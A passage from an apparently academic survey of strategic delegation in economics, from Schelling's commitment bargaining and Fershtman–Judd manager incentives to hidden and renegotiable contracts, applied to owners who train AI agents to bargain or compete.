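The idea that an owner can gain by changing an agent's incentives is much older than machine learning. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is their limit won't convince the seller, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000, so they would really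 refuse it. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling describes two ways a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose. The owner can give the agent instructions that the other side can see are hard to change, or the agent can have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. A trained network could work either way, since it has its own objective and will follow its learned policy until somebody changes it.

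The danger is that both sides commit themselves. If the seller has already made a binding promise not to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each signing a final offer before the other's arrives. Two owners who separately train stubborn agents are in a similar position.

Economists later applied the idea to managers. In Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, each owner cares only about profit but can pay a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

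$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{sales}$$

A manager paid this way acts as if each unit cost $\alpha c$ instead of $c$. With the demand and costs from the example above, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives $\alpha = 0.8$ in equilibrium. The managers then act as if each unit cost 2/5, and each firm earns 1/50. Kolumbus and Nisan later obtained the same numbers for learning agents. Fershtman and Judd also found that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini call sales incentives the typical prisoner's dilemma of this literature, and show that owners can escape it in some markets if they must bargain with their managers over the contracts.

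Owners sometimes want less aggressive agents. When Fershtman and Judd's firms sell competing products and set prices instead of quantities, the owners pay managers to hold back on sales, because a manager who raises the price leads the rival to raise its price too, which benefits both firms. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let owners put a weight on the rival's profit, as in the prosocial reward formula. They found that under linear demand and constant costs, the owners end up with the same outcome whether their managers compete on price or quantity.

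For example, suppose production costs nothing and each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

| Agents choose | Profit with two selfish agents | Equilibrium weight on the rival's profit | Profit with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 32 each | +1/3 | 33.75 each |
| Quantities | 34.56 each | −1/5 | 33.75 each |

When the agents set prices, each owner does better by making its own agent slightly prosocial, because the rival responds to restraint with restraint. Both owners gain when both do this. When the agents set quantities, the rival gives way to aggression, as in hold-or-concede, so each owner does better by making its agent slightly spiteful, but both lose when both do it. The stag hunt is closer to the price-setting case, which is why Peysakhovich and Lerer could raise an agent's own payoff by making it prosocial.

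### Visible, hidden and revisable objectives

Schelling's buyer gains nothing from the bet unless the seller knows about it. Fershtman and Judd likewise assume that managers know each other's incentives, arguing that repeated play would reveal them anyway. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents see only each other's actions, but over many rounds the rival's agent adapts to firm 1's extra output without needing to know that firm 1 reported a false cost. Learners trained concurrently also adapt to each other's actions without needing to know each other's objectives.

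A rival that has stopped learning won't adapt to a new objective. In the output game, reporting a cost of 3/8 would then only make firm 1's agent produce too much. The same is true if the rival's owner trained its agent in private against another partner.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) examined contracts that the other side can't see. If the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, hidden contracts don't change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes. The other side can't respond to terms it doesn't know, so the owner has no reason to distort them. When these conditions fail, as Katz thinks they typically do, a contract the owner writes for other reasons, such as sharing risk, may still commit the agent.

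Hiring an agent can also work when the contract's terms are hidden, as long as the other side can see that there is an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, analyse a game in which a proposer can offer a responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder negotiating in person would accept the $1, but could instead hire an agent whose pay depends on rejecting the low offer and accepting the high one. If the proposer can see this contract, it offers $5.

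If the proposer can see only that the responder has hired an agent, both outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the high offer is more plausible, because nobody would pay for an agent just to accept the $1 they could have accepted themselves. This reasoning is less convincing for software, which owners may use because it's cheaper than a human negotiator. *Unobserved Delegation* finds that the benefit of a hidden agent also depends on whether the owner gives it incentives or direct instructions, whether the game is repeated and how likely the other side is to find out.

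Over the long run, owners might copy whichever objectives have earned the most. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population in which preferences that produce higher payoffs spread. Any stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, but if they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the actual payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Seeing preferences helps because a player can then adjust its behaviour to the kind of partner it faces, whereas an agent trained on the sum of both payoffs cooperates with everybody.

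An owner can also choose how the agent learns. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) analyses a meta-game in which each player's move is a learning algorithm. Choosing the algorithm adds options that the tables above leave out, such as the reciprocal agents that Piche and colleagues trained, which cooperate only while their partner does.

Finally, a commitment is worth little if the owner can easily cancel it. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, study owners who can rewrite the agent's contract after the other side has moved. In their bargaining game, a low offer is worth 1 to the responder's side and a high offer is worth 2. The agent keeps the proceeds but must pay its owner 2 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it refuses. It therefore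 refuses a low offer, losing 0.5 instead of 1, and accepts a high offer, which lets it break even. Knowing this, the proposer makes the high offer.

But if the proposer makes the low offer anyway, the owner and the agent would be better off sharing 1 than getting nothing, so they have a reason to rewrite the contract and accept. A proposer who expects this will make the low offer, and the commitment fails.

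Gerratana and Koçkesen show that it can survive if the owner sees only whether the agent accepted, not what the proposer offered. An agent that asks to pay less than 2 might have received the high offer and be trying to keep part of it, so the owner refuses to change the contract. By the same logic, an owner who reads every message and can retrain or overrule the agent during a negotiation may get worse offers than one who can't.
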